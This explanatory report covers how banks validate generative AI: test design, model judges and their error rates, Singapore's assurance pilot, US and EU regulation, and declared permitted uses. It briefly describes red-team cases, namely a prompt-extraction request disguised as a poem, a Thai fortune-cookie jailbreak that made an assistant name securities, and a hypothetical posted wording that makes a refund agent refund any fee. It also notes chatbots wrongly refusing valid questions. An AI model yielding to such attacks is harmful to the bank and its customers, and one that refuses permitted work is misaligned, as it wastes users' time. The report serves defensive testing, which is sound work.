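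Validators also use the ranking of harms to decide what not to test. In AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025), the consultancy PwC tested a chatbot that staff at UOB, a Singapore bank, use to answer questions about companies from the companies' public reports. PwC rated inaccurate, inconsistent and incomplete answers as high risks and tested for all three. It rated bias as a low to medium risk and did not test for it because staff review each answer before using it, a reason that holds only while they review carefully.

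Next, the validators write test cases, each pairing a request with a description of an acceptable answer. For the policy assistant, they might include these:

| Kind of request | Example | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | May I accept a $150 dinner from a supplier? | The limit, the approval rule and a citation |
| Exception | The same, from a supplier bidding for a contract | No, whatever the value |
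| Not in the documents | A question about a policy the bank has not written | The documents do not cover this |
| Out of scope | Which shares should I buy for my pension? | A refusal |
| Hostile | A request for a poem containing the assistant's hidden instructions | A refusal that reveals nothing |

Past questions to the compliance helpdesk are a good source of test questions. If there are none, a language model can generate questions from the documents, but these tend to borrow the documents' wording. An employee who wants to take a client to the football may not know that the policy calls it "corporate hospitality". IMDA describes a free tool for testing questions that the documents do not cover, KnowOrNot, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech. It removes one piece of information at a time from the source material, so testers can see whether the model still answers when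 it should decline for lack of information.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 6% after 50 tests without a failure, or 1.5% after 200. Sets of this size can expose common faults but can't show that serious ones are rare. Catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. In a guest article in the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI estimates about 10,000, and IMDA repeats the figure, but that many prompts have only a 63% chance of producing even one such failure.

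Out-of-scope test requests are most useful when they resemble requests the application is meant to handle. IMDA suggests testing a flight-booking application by asking it to book a hotel or cancel someone else's ticket. Validators should also count wrongful refusals. In AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025), the testing firm Verify AI examined an insurer's chatbot and found that many of the errors in its accuracy scores were refusals to answer valid questions. Combining refusals and wrong answers into one error rate hides a difference that matters to the bank, because a refusal wastes an employee's time, while a wrong answer may lead the employee to break a rule.

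AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* describes hostile tests of an assistant for staff at the technology arm of KBank, a Thai bank. The assistant was supposed to give facts about insurance and benefits but no advice. The testing firm Vulcan combined 11 threats, 29 attack techniques and four language formats into 1,276 cases. The assistant named specific securities when asked in Thai to write a fortune-cookie message about the best shares to buy. Attacks in Thai written with Roman letters succeeded less often, but Vulcan found that the assistant had not fully understood them. Validators therefore need to include some harmless questions in every language they test, to tell whether an assistant is behaving safely or just failing to understand.

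### Rubrics, repeat runs and pass marks

The rubric sets out what graders should count as a good answer. For long answers, IMDA recommends splitting the text into separate claims and calculating precision and completeness. Precision is the share of the assistant's claims that are accurate. Completeness is the number of accurate claims divided by the number of claims in the expected answer.

Suppose the expected answer about the supplier's dinner makes four claims: the limit is $100, anything above it needs written approval, staff must log the gift within five days, and nobody may accept anything from a supplier bidding for a contract. The assistant gets the limit and the approval rule right, but says the deadline is thirty days and leaves out the ban. Its precision is 2/3 and its completeness is 2/4. Neither figure reflects that the missing ban could get somebody fired, so the rubric should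 list the omissions that fail an answer outright. AI Verify Foundation gives the example of a colonoscopy summary, where the wrong number of polyps might invalidate the whole score.

Graders also need precise definitions. Some testers call an answer faithful if the source documents support it, and others if the documents do not contradict it. An invented rule about something the documents never mention would fail under the first definition and pass under the second. Even a supported answer can still be wrong if the search returned last year's policy.

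A model can also reach a correct answer by luck when the search returns irrelevant passages, so validators should test the search separately by comparing the passages it returned with the ones it should have found. At Changi General Hospital in Singapore, the tester Softserve separately checked two steps of an application that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up. It compared the facts the model extracted with an expert's list, then checked the recommendation against the decision tree in the medical guideline. Ordinary code could run both checks, so neither needed another language model to evaluate the output.

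The validators then repeat the test because answers vary from run to run. If the assistant fails a question on one run in five, a single run will miss the fault 80% of the time. Asking 200 questions five times each measures this variability, but the sample is still 200 questions, and the upper bound on the failure rate for new questions depends mainly on that number.

IMDA recommends setting pass marks before testing so that the results don't influence them, though it allows later changes with a proper justification. Some failures deserve zero tolerance. Litmus, a GovTech service with 1,600 prompts for testing government chatbots, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, but even one piece of harmful specialist advice should be investigated, whatever the overall score.

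A pass mark also has to allow for chance, as in Zhao's billing example. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%, the bank can accept at most four failures in 200 independent questions, which means a pass mark of 98%.

A pass supports a claim about the listed tasks in one application, with its particular documents, instructions and model. It does not cover unlisted uses, such as drafting replies to customers' complaints, or other applications built on the same model. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* reports that the same model could pass or fail hallucination tests in different systems, depending on the structure of the prompt and the context.

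### Model judges and their errors

Checking hundreds of free-text answers against policy documents takes experts a long time, so testers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another AI system's outputs. They did so for at least 13 of the 17 applications in the Singapore pilot. The judge receives the question, the answer, the rubric and usually a reference text, and returns a verdict.

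In the UOB test, a language model split each answer into clauses, and software searched the original company report for passages relevant to each one. If the passages conflicted with the clause, the judge recorded a contradiction. If the search found nothing relevant, the clause counted as a hallucination. The test could therefore count a true statement as a hallucination if the search missed the relevant passage.

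IMDA lists inconsistency between runs and a preference for longer answers among the faults of model judges. A judge may also share the biases of the system it grades, although PwC's Leigh Bates wrote in the pilot report that the firm had not seen this in its assessments. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, attributes most of the problem to badly posed questions. He recommends giving the judge a list of statements that would be true of any compliant message and having it check each one, instead of asking whether the message is "ethical". *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) also uses smaller units, called Legal Data Points. Its grades for legal answers followed experts' grades more closely than earlier methods did, and the approach helped human graders agree with one another.

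To find out whether a judge is good enough, validators have people grade a sample of the same outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose the results for 100 outputs are as follows:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Human fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds good. But each passes 90% of outputs, so even if they graded at random at those rates, they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and so agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

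$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A judge that passed every output would also agree with the human on 90 of the 100, but its kappa would be 0 because that agreement is no better than chance.

In the table, the human failed ten outputs, and the judge caught only five of them. Validators should therefore report sensitivity and specificity along with kappa. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, here 50%. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes, here 85 out of 90, or about 94%. Both measures assume the human grade is correct, so it helps to have two experts grade the same sample first. If they often disagree, the rubric needs rewriting before validators attribute errors to the judge.

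With sensitivity and specificity, validators can correct a failure rate that a judge has measured. Epidemiologists do the same when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the true failure rate is $p$, the judge's flags consist of the real failures it catches and the good answers it flags by mistake:

$$\text{flag rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

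Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\text{flag rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 6% of the policy assistant's answers. The true failure rate is then 0.03/0.77, or about 3.9%. Of every 1,000 answers, about 39 are bad; the judge flags 31 of them and misses 8. It also flags 29 good answers, so almost half of its flags are false alarms, even though it correctly passes 97% of good answers.

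The correction is only as reliable as the figures that go into it. If the 97% specificity came from 200 good answers, six of which the judge wrongly flagged, its 95% interval runs from about 93.6% to 98.9%. With the other two figures held fixed, the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 6%. Having experts check more answers by hand would narrow this range, and when the judge flags few answers, that may be a better use of their time than writing more test questions.

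Sensitivity is harder to estimate because failures are rare. A random sample of 200 answers with a 4% failure rate would contain only about eight failures. Validators can add answers with deliberate errors, but these may be easier for a judge to detect than natural ones. They can also grade more of the answers that the judge flagged. They then need to grade some of the answers it passed, which include every failure it missed, and weight the two groups by their shares of all answers.

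### Are stable answers correct?

Stability is an attractive substitute for accuracy because a bank can measure it without an answer key. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* (Maheshwari, *Journal of Risk Model Validation*) proposes three quantitative proxies as evidence that a model's reasoning is reliable. They cover how much answers change with the wording of the request (prompt variance), how consistent the answers are (stability), and how well they match people's judgements (human alignment).

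Maheshwari's case study covers a language model that reduces alerts in sanctions screening. Banks compare customers and payments with lists of sanctioned people and companies, and most alerts are harmless matches between similar names. The article concludes that generative AI improved precision and auditability under existing governance. Precision is the share of alerts that are genuine matches. A model can raise it even while closing some genuine matches, so a validator would also need to know how many it closed. None of the three proxies measures that directly, unless the people whose judgements define "human alignment" have reviewed enough of the closed alerts.

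When a question has only one right answer, low stability proves that some responses are wrong. AI Verify Foundation gives two versions of the metric that PwC used for UOB's yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. One is the share of repeated responses that match the most common answer, and the other is the share that remain correct. The second share can't exceed the first, because all correct responses to a question give the same answer. If the most common answer appears in six runs out of ten, accuracy on that question is at most 60%.

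High stability proves much less. If the policy assistant's search always returns an outdated gifts policy, the assistant may give the old limit in all ten runs, which would give it 100% stability and zero accuracy. Repeating the question helps to reveal errors that vary from run to run, but not errors in the documents, the search or the model's training that affect every run alike.

For longer answers, PwC converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. This adds another weakness, because two answers can score as very similar even when one gives the limit as $100 and the other as $1,000.

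Low prompt variance can be a fault. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research*, which covers its tests of a legal question-answering service for the Singapore Academy of Law, reports that a small change in how someone frames a legal question can change the correct answer. The policy assistant should likewise answer differently once an employee mentions that the supplier is bidding for a contract. Validators need some pairs of questions that should get the same answer and some that should get different answers, and only someone who knows the policy can tell which are which.

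### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the pilot in February 2025 and paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, though some only for selected users, and a person reviewed the output in 12. The testers had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application and test the whole application, not just the model inside it.

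Thirteen of the 17 projects had difficulty finding or generating suitable test data, the most common problem. Five faced confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions, and four could not see enough of what happened inside the application. Public benchmarks were little help. Testers used them in five projects to test for general risks such as toxic content or insecure code, but not to check whether answers drawn from an organisation's own documents were accurate. Deciding what to test took so long that most testers ran only a few hundred cases.

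The UOB project shows that a test can differ greatly from the deployed system. PwC could not use the bank's actual prompts or expert-validated answers because they were confidential, so it wrote substitutes based on ten companies' public documents. The outputs came from manual runs in a separate copy of the chatbot. The work took about 600 hours, and AI Verify Foundation describes the measured performance as only a proxy for the deployed tool's performance. The chatbot's users choose their prompts from a library, which makes it easier to test than an assistant that accepts any question.

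Verify AI's test of the road-safety chatbot was much larger, with 10,000 ordinary queries, 100,000 on related matters that the source document might not cover, and 50,000 hostile ones. The test took under 50 hours of staff time and cost less than £1,000 in fees for commercial models. Hallucinations were frequent but hard to verify, because the testers could see only the final answers, not the passages behind them. The testers also found model judges unreliable without additional safeguards, and used human graders and statistical checks to control the judges' errors.

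The organisers did not ask for the test results, so there is no pass rate for the 17 applications. The pilot is better evidence about how testers work than about how well generative applications perform. It also does not show which testing method finds the most faults, because each application had its own tests and usually only one testing firm.

A standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) counts 30 applications from 14 sectors in total. This probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest cohort has 13. Those 13 include a clinical guidance chatbot for junior doctors and an accounting application that uses agents.

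Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), test results stay with the deployer and the tester, and regulators who take part are not expected to certify anything. On 18 May 2026, Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, announced a scheme to accredit the testing firms. The scheme should help a bank choose a competent tester, but the bank will still have to decide which tasks to test and what failure rate it can accept.

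## Can a bank restore the bounds by declaring permitted uses?

US banks that want to use generative AI have had little official guidance on what to test or how thoroughly. In footnote 3 of SR 26-2, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the OCC left generative and agentic AI outside their model risk guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, the agencies say they still expect banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for anything the guidance does not cover. They warn in footnote 1 that they may take action over violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

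Other rules still apply. FINOS, an open-source software foundation for the finance industry, lists fair lending law, the rules on notifying people who are refused credit, New York's financial services regulations and federal expectations about suppliers. It argues that banks no longer have a single framework for defending a model.

Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained the exclusion in the speech *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*. Bowman said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose over the years, and that fast-changing technologies may need a different approach. Bowman expects "other risk-management and governance practices" to cover generative and agentic AI, and suggested asking whether the bank will use a tool for material tasks, whether employees in general or only some can use it, and whether it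 directly affects customers.

In April the OCC said that the three agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* explains, such a request lets agencies gather views before they decide whether to act. It imposes no rules. The law firm Orrick (2026) found the same plan in the OCC's next risk report in May, and on 9 July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it since.

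### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework for its own examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law already defines as AI, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. In practice the framework mostly concerns generative and agentic AI, since SR 26-2 covers the rest.

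The framework places no new obligations on banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners may use it to decide what to look at, and should adjust their work to the bank's size and the importance of each use. They should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks will probably study the document anyway. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that it gives them an idea of what examiners may consider.

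The OCC divides the framework into sixteen components under six pillars. Two components, human controls and cybersecurity, each come under two pillars.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
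| Control | What could prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
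| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; suppliers; internal audit and independent challenge |

The risk classification determines how much control a system needs. A bank may base it on the potential consequences of a failure, the transfer of agency (how far decisions and actions pass from people to the system) and the degree of human oversight. The system's technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. SR 26-2 excludes deterministic rules from its definition of a model, so the simple agent might never have reached a model validator.

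Morrison Foerster lists further factors a bank could consider, including whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, what permissions the system has and which other systems depend on it. The bank may assess each use case before deployment and again after a material change. It would therefore approve each use case separately, and one language model could have a different rating in each application.

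### What a bank would write down

Under "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use", as Morrison Foerster summarises it, a bank may record six things before deployment and after any material change:

1. what it designed the system to do
2. what it did not design the system to do
3. who or what may invoke the system, which could include other software
4. which data and systems it may access
5. which actions it could take
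6. when a person may have to review its work, or the bank may have to suspend it.

The bank can link these limits to its inventory, which also records the system's owner, origin, and level of autonomy, as well as how the bank monitors it and would operate without it.

The loan model's inventory entry also listed expected uses and restrictions. But that model only returned a number for a loan officer to act on, so nobody had to record what the model itself could do. The new entries on access and actions are closer to the permissions a bank gives a new employee. They let the bank limit a system's effects even when nobody can list the requests the system will receive.

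Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC says some principles of model risk management "may be instructive", but lets banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation. A bank can consider the consequences of failure, how quickly the system changes, how much its answers vary between runs, and how far it depends on outside suppliers or continuously updated models.

A bank would have to change how it carries out the three components of validation in SR 26-2. Validators assess conceptual soundness by examining a model's design and data, but a bank that rents a language model can see very little of either. They can still examine what the bank controls, such as the standing instructions, the documents the system searches and its permissions. For outcomes analysis, they would mostly have to grade samples of the system's work, since many outputs have no later outcome, such as a default,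 to check them against. For monitoring, the OCC suggests looking at rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. A system that is right 99.9% of the time could still be unacceptable if its errors include large payments to the wrong people.

Letting banks decide how independent their validators must be could weaken validation as well as strengthen it. The OCC says that higher-consequence uses may warrant more independent validation, which implies that lower-consequence uses may need less. If a business team rates its own tool as low risk and then reviews it, an error in the rating could go unnoticed, so someone outside the team should at least check the rating.

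### Two declarations compared

Suppose a bank wants to deploy two systems. One is a customer-service agent that can refund account fees, which goes a step beyond the billing service in Zhao's example because it can move money. The other is a general chat assistant for all staff, which can only produce text. The bank might fill in the six entries like this:

| Entry | Refund agent | General assistant |
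|---|---|---|
| Designed for | Refunding account fees that the bank charged in error | Writing, summarising, analysis and research |
| Not designed for | Disputed purchases, fraud claims, loan charges | Credit decisions, legal advice |
| Who may invoke it | A logged-in customer, about that customer's own account | Any employee |
| Data and systems | The customer's fees over the past year; the fee policy; the refund system | Whatever the employee types or pastes in |
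| Actions | Refunds of up to $50 each and $100 per customer per year | Producing text |
| Review or suspension | A person decides larger refunds; the agent stops before a day's refunds exceed $10,000 | The employee checks each answer before using it |

An examiner could find an answer to every question in either declaration, but the two differ in how much the bank can enforce.

#### The refund agent

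Ordinary software can enforce most of the refund agent's limits, provided the checks run outside the language model. It can check the login, restrict access to account records and reject a payment above $50. Without the annual limit, a customer could get around the $50 limit by asking for a $120 refund in three parts of $40.

The limits cap the bank's losses even when its test results no longer apply. Suppose validators try 300 independent requests and find no wrongful refunds. By the rule of three, the rate of wrongful refunds is below 1%. If the agent handles 1,000 requests a day, it might make up to ten wrongful refunds, costing at most $500. Then someone finds wording that persuades the agent to refund any fee, and posts it online. The next day's requests no longer resemble the test requests, so the 1% bound no longer applies. But the bank still can't lose more than $10,000 that day,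 or more than $100 to any one customer in a year.

Validators can also base their tests on the declaration. They might ask for a $49 refund and a $51 refund, ask about somebody else's account, or describe a disputed purchase as a fee. They can grade each of the agent's decisions the same day by comparing it with the fee policy and the account record, whereas the loan model's validators had to wait a year to see which borrowers defaulted.

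New uses are visible as well. If the bank wants the agent to refund loan charges, someone has to give it access to the loan system. The bank can require a new declaration and a new round of tests before granting that access.

The payment limits do not cover what the agent tells customers. It could promise a refund that never arrives, give bad advice about an overdraft, or refuse refunds that customers are due. If it wrongly refused people who write poor English more often than others, the bank might be treating some groups of customers unfairly while its refund total looked normal. Validators therefore have to sample refusals and conversations as well as payments. The declaration makes the financial loss small and the rest of the testing easier to plan.

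The OCC distinguishes human-in-the-loop control, where a person approves an output or action before it takes effect, from human-on-the-loop control, where a person monitors the system and can intervene. The bank could require a person to approve refunds above $50 and have someone monitor smaller ones. Monitoring works only if that person has the authority to stop the agent and a practical way to do so.

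#### The general assistant

Most of the general assistant's entries, such as "any employee" and "whatever the employee types," exclude almost nothing. The entry for actions is short because the assistant takes none, but the text it writes can still influence what employees do.

The declaration's one substantial restriction is its list of prohibited uses, which the bank would struggle to enforce. Suppose a lending officer pastes in a company's accounts, asks for a summary of its weaknesses, and then declines the company's application for a $2 million loan. The declaration does not settle whether the bank used the assistant for a credit decision, since the officer made the decision. A colleague might paste in the same accounts and ask the same question to prepare a training session, which the declaration allows. A filter that reads requests could not tell the two uses apart, because they differ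 in what each employee does with the answer.

The bank's rule about material changes also depends on somebody noticing the change, and a new use of the assistant leaves no obvious trace. An employee can start one just by typing a different request, whereas the refund agent needs a new permission before it can do a new kind of job.

The risk classification has a similar problem. Going by the OCC's example, an internal drafting tool would probably get a low rating, but the OCC was describing a model limited to drafting. Some employees will use a general assistant to write a farewell card, and others to analyse a borrower. The bank may apply too little control to the lending work if it rates the assistant by its typical use, but rating it by its most serious use will apply lending controls to even the farewell cards.

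Testing more uses helps only partly. If the bank tests twenty common uses that account for 90% of requests, the upper bound on the overall failure rate stays above 10% no matter how thorough the tests are, because the untested requests could all fail.

The declaration still has some value. The bank can rule out some failures by keeping the assistant disconnected from customer records and payment systems, although employees can still paste customer data into it. It can also limit access to trained staff, in line with Bowman's second question.

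A more effective step is to move the important uses into separate tools. The bank could build one tool that summarises accounts for lending officers and another that answers questions about the gifts policy, each with its own declaration, test set and log. Each tool would then go through approval by use case. The uses left in the general assistant should be less serious, provided staff use the separate tools for the important work.

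The bank could go further and replace the assistant with a menu of approved tools, but part of the assistant's value comes from uses that nobody thought to list. Employees who find the menu too narrow may turn to personal AI accounts, where the bank has no logs and no contract with the supplier. The bank may reasonably keep the general assistant for low-consequence work and accept that much of its use is untested. It should then record that it has accepted this risk, because a validation report on twenty uses does not cover the others.

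### Flexibility or a missing framework?

Reactions to the exclusion in SR 26-2 partly concerned whether the old guidance could have worked for such systems. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion column, defends the agencies' flexibility. It argues that validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" when suppliers keep updating a model, its inputs keep changing, and its uses depend on its users' ingenuity. The boundary between appropriate and inappropriate use is therefore not fixed, and banks have to manage it actively.

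The column describes the general assistant well but is too pessimistic about the refund agent. The bank can test the agent against a definite policy before launch and limit the damage if the tests miss something. The column also exaggerates the contrast with older models when it claims that a credit model's behaviour can be "fully understood in advance". In their backtests, Casellina and colleagues found predictions that looked too low even in models that banks had used for years.

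Its other argument is that a bank may be less safe if it holds back a defensive tool until the tool passes a process designed for loan-loss models. Anthropic's Mythos model can find real software vulnerabilities at machine speed, and attackers are probably using similar tools. This supports faster approval for some uses, with limits on what the tool may do. The argument is weaker for a customer-facing agent, because spending a few weeks testing one would not leave the bank more exposed to attack.

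American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion column, criticizes the agencies for putting nothing in place of the framework they removed. It accepts that they were right to remove a framework that did not fit, and that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. But examiners can still ask a bank how it tests and monitors its generative AI and who can challenge the results, and the bank has no agreed standard for a good answer.

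According to the column, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though the agencies had issued it as guidance. Banks therefore have some reason to think that a document without formal force may still affect them in practice, including a framework that examiners may use but banks are not required to.

It also criticises banks that rely on a governance committee, a list of approved tools and a ban on all others. A ban is only an instruction, and governance requires auditable evidence that people follow it and a consequence when they do not. The refund agent's declaration comes with such evidence, because software logs each payment it allows or blocks, while the general assistant's declaration is mostly an instruction to staff. The column suggests reviewing the logs of staff requests for context as well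 as keywords, which might catch the lending officer who pasted in a borrower's accounts.

Both columns say that banks remain responsible for generative AI and that the old procedure fits it badly, so they disagree less than their headlines suggest. Neither considers the OCC's November framework, which partly answers the critics' objection. The framework gives examiners at national banks a common set of topics, and the declaration gives them something concrete to request. But the framework is voluntary for banks, and it lets them decide how much evidence is enough, which was the critics' main concern.

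Other authorities have been moving in the same direction. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so these materials could reach far more institutions than the OCC's framework. A week later, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that attorneys general wanted Congress to reverse the federal agencies' exclusion of agentic AI from their guidance. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) cited six people in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

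### Canada and Singapore

CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. Canada has kept AI inside model risk management. Its banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods and does not require the output to be a quantitative estimate. The guideline applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks.

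The Monetary Authority of Singapore chose separate guidelines for AI. Its draft, released for consultation in November 2025, covers generative AI and agents at all financial institutions. The Authority asks each institution to keep an inventory of its AI and rate the importance of each use based on the potential impact, the complexity of the AI and the institution's reliance on it. The OCC, by contrast, plays down technical sophistication.

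Under either approach, the refund agent and the general assistant would both need an inventory entry and a risk rating. Whoever rated the assistant would still have to decide whether to base the rating on its typical use or its most serious one.

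## How does EU law built on intended purpose treat general-purpose AI?

Under EU law, the risk rating of a general assistant depends on what its provider, the organisation that supplies it, says it is for. The AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) classes a system as high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use on the Act's list of such uses. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

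The original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Parliament and the Council added one during negotiations. The law now regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

### How the declared purpose determines the tests

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already requires an outside body to check. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III, an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas, including employment, access to essential services such as credit, and border control.

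Because the class follows the purpose, software that reads a CV can fall into different classes depending on who uses it and why. These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026):

| Use | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate tailors a CV to a vacancy | Not high-risk | The candidate controls the use, outside the employer's selection process |
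| An employer files CV details in a searchable database | Exempt | The task is narrow and does not affect selection |
| An employer books interviews | Exempt | The task is purely logistical |
| An employer scores or ranks applicants | High-risk | The output influences who gets the job |

The exemptions from the high-risk class cover limited tasks that do not materially influence a decision. They never apply to profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person. Having someone review the output is also not enough to exempt a system, because the review does not change what the system is for.

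Once a system is classed as high-risk, its provider must base risk assessment and testing on the declared purpose. Under Article 9, the provider must assess the risks of using the system for that purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, recruiters might use a tool meant to support their judgement to reject everyone it ranks outside the top ten without reading their applications. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance to suit the purpose.

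The provider then needs a conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, Article 43 lets the provider do this check without an outside body, which is less independent than a bank's validation.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

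Article 9 requires providers to test for foreseeable misuse only if their system is already classified as high-risk.

### Rules for models without a declared use

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. A general-purpose AI system uses such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. For example, a chat assistant is a general-purpose system that uses a language model as its general-purpose model.

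Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Unless their model qualifies for an open-source exemption, providers must also document how they trained and tested it, and tell firms that build on it what it can and cannot do. The documentation must include the tasks the provider intends the model to perform, but the Act doesn't set a minimum level of performance for them.

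Providers have heavier duties if their model poses systemic risk, which is a risk of large-scale harm specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet these duties. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider that follows the code must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The assurance role is closest to that of a bank's validators.

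Regulators cannot use a declared purpose to decide which models need the heavier duties, since a general-purpose model may not have one. The Act uses computing power instead. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Engineers often estimate the figure for a standard language model as follows:

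$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the threshold.

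Developers can calculate training compute before training starts, because they have to reserve the computers, whereas they can test capabilities only once a model exists. The figure also doesn't depend on how customers later use the model. But compute is an input to training, and it indicates capability only if developers get similar results from similar amounts of it.

### Is compute still a good trigger?

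Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Kaplan also reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A commenter pointed out that Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

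The EU's threshold is $10^{25}$ operations, ten times lower than the $10^{26}$ threshold for which Kaplan's figures would be a serious problem. A model that took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations would be well under Kaplan's figure but three times over the EU threshold. Anthropic adds that many of the models used considerably less than $10^{26}$, but doesn't say whether any fell below $10^{25}$.

A fixed threshold will still cover fewer of the capable models over time. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would reach the $10^{25}$ threshold after $\ln 10 / \ln 3$, or about 2.1 years. After that, developers could build an equally capable model without triggering the presumption.

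The rate of decline may depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little or not at all at low compute and more as compute grows. This makes a very small run less likely to produce a frontier model, but it is little reassurance about runs just under $10^{25}$, which are large enough to benefit.

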